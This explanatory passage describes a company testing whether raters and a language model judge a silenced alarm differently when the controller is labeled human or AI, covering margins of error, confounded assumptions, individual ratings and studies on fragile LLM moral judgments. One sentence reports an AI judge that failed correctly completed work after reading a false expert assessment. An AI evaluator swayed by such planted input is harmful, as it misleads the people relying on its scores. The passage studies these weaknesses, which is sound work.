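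The company runs a separate test for a double standard. It recruits 200 outside raters and tells half that the controller was a person and half that it was an AI. Their average rating of the decision is 6.1 for the person and 6.8 for the AI. With a standard deviation of 2, the gap of 0.7 has a margin of error of about 0.55, so it probably isn't due to chance. But the raters also give the AI a higher score for knowledge, 9.1 against 7.6. Some assume that a tired person had overlooked the record of past alarms.

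The company therefore rewrites both versions to say that the controller had just read the record, and recruits 200 new raters. The gap falls to 0.1, again with a margin of 0.55. This suggests that people had assumed different facts rather than applied different rules, although the change between the two tests could be due to chance. If the gap had stayed at 0.7 with equal scores for knowledge, control and the other facts, the company would have had better evidence of a double standard.

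Finally, the company reports the individual ratings as well as their average. The eight first ratings were 2, 3, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8. The two low ones came from reviewers who knew that, under the company's manual, controllers must silence any alarm that repeats within an hour, as this one had. The average of 6 alone would not show this disagreement, which helps the company find an instruction it has to change. If reports never show disagreement, the reviewers may be influencing one another. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes an AI judge that confirmed another system had correctly moved all 200 rows of a database, but after reading a false assessment from a supposed expert, lowered its score from 0.99 to 0.70 and failed the work.

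The company also has 400 other silenced alarms to check, and uses a language model to decide which were reckless. Small changes in wording can alter such verdicts. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' moral judgments could change when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), models judged personal conflicts described by one of the people involved. Changes to the description reversed 54% of verdicts that nobody was at fault and 51% of verdicts that everyone was, but only 9% of verdicts that blamed the other person. The company should therefore have people check the cases in which the model blames nobody or everyone.

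The University of Zurich article *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* suggests running each evaluation with and without the source, or checking the results with a second model. The company adapts this by submitting each alarm twice, once with the controller labeled as human and once as an AI. The verdict changes in 24 of the 400 cases. If the model were only inconsistent, about 12 of these changes should be harsher on the AI and 12 on the human. Instead, 20 are harsher on the AI and 4 on the human, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 500 tests. The company removes the label from the records, has people review the 24 cases, and repeats the test when it changes the model.
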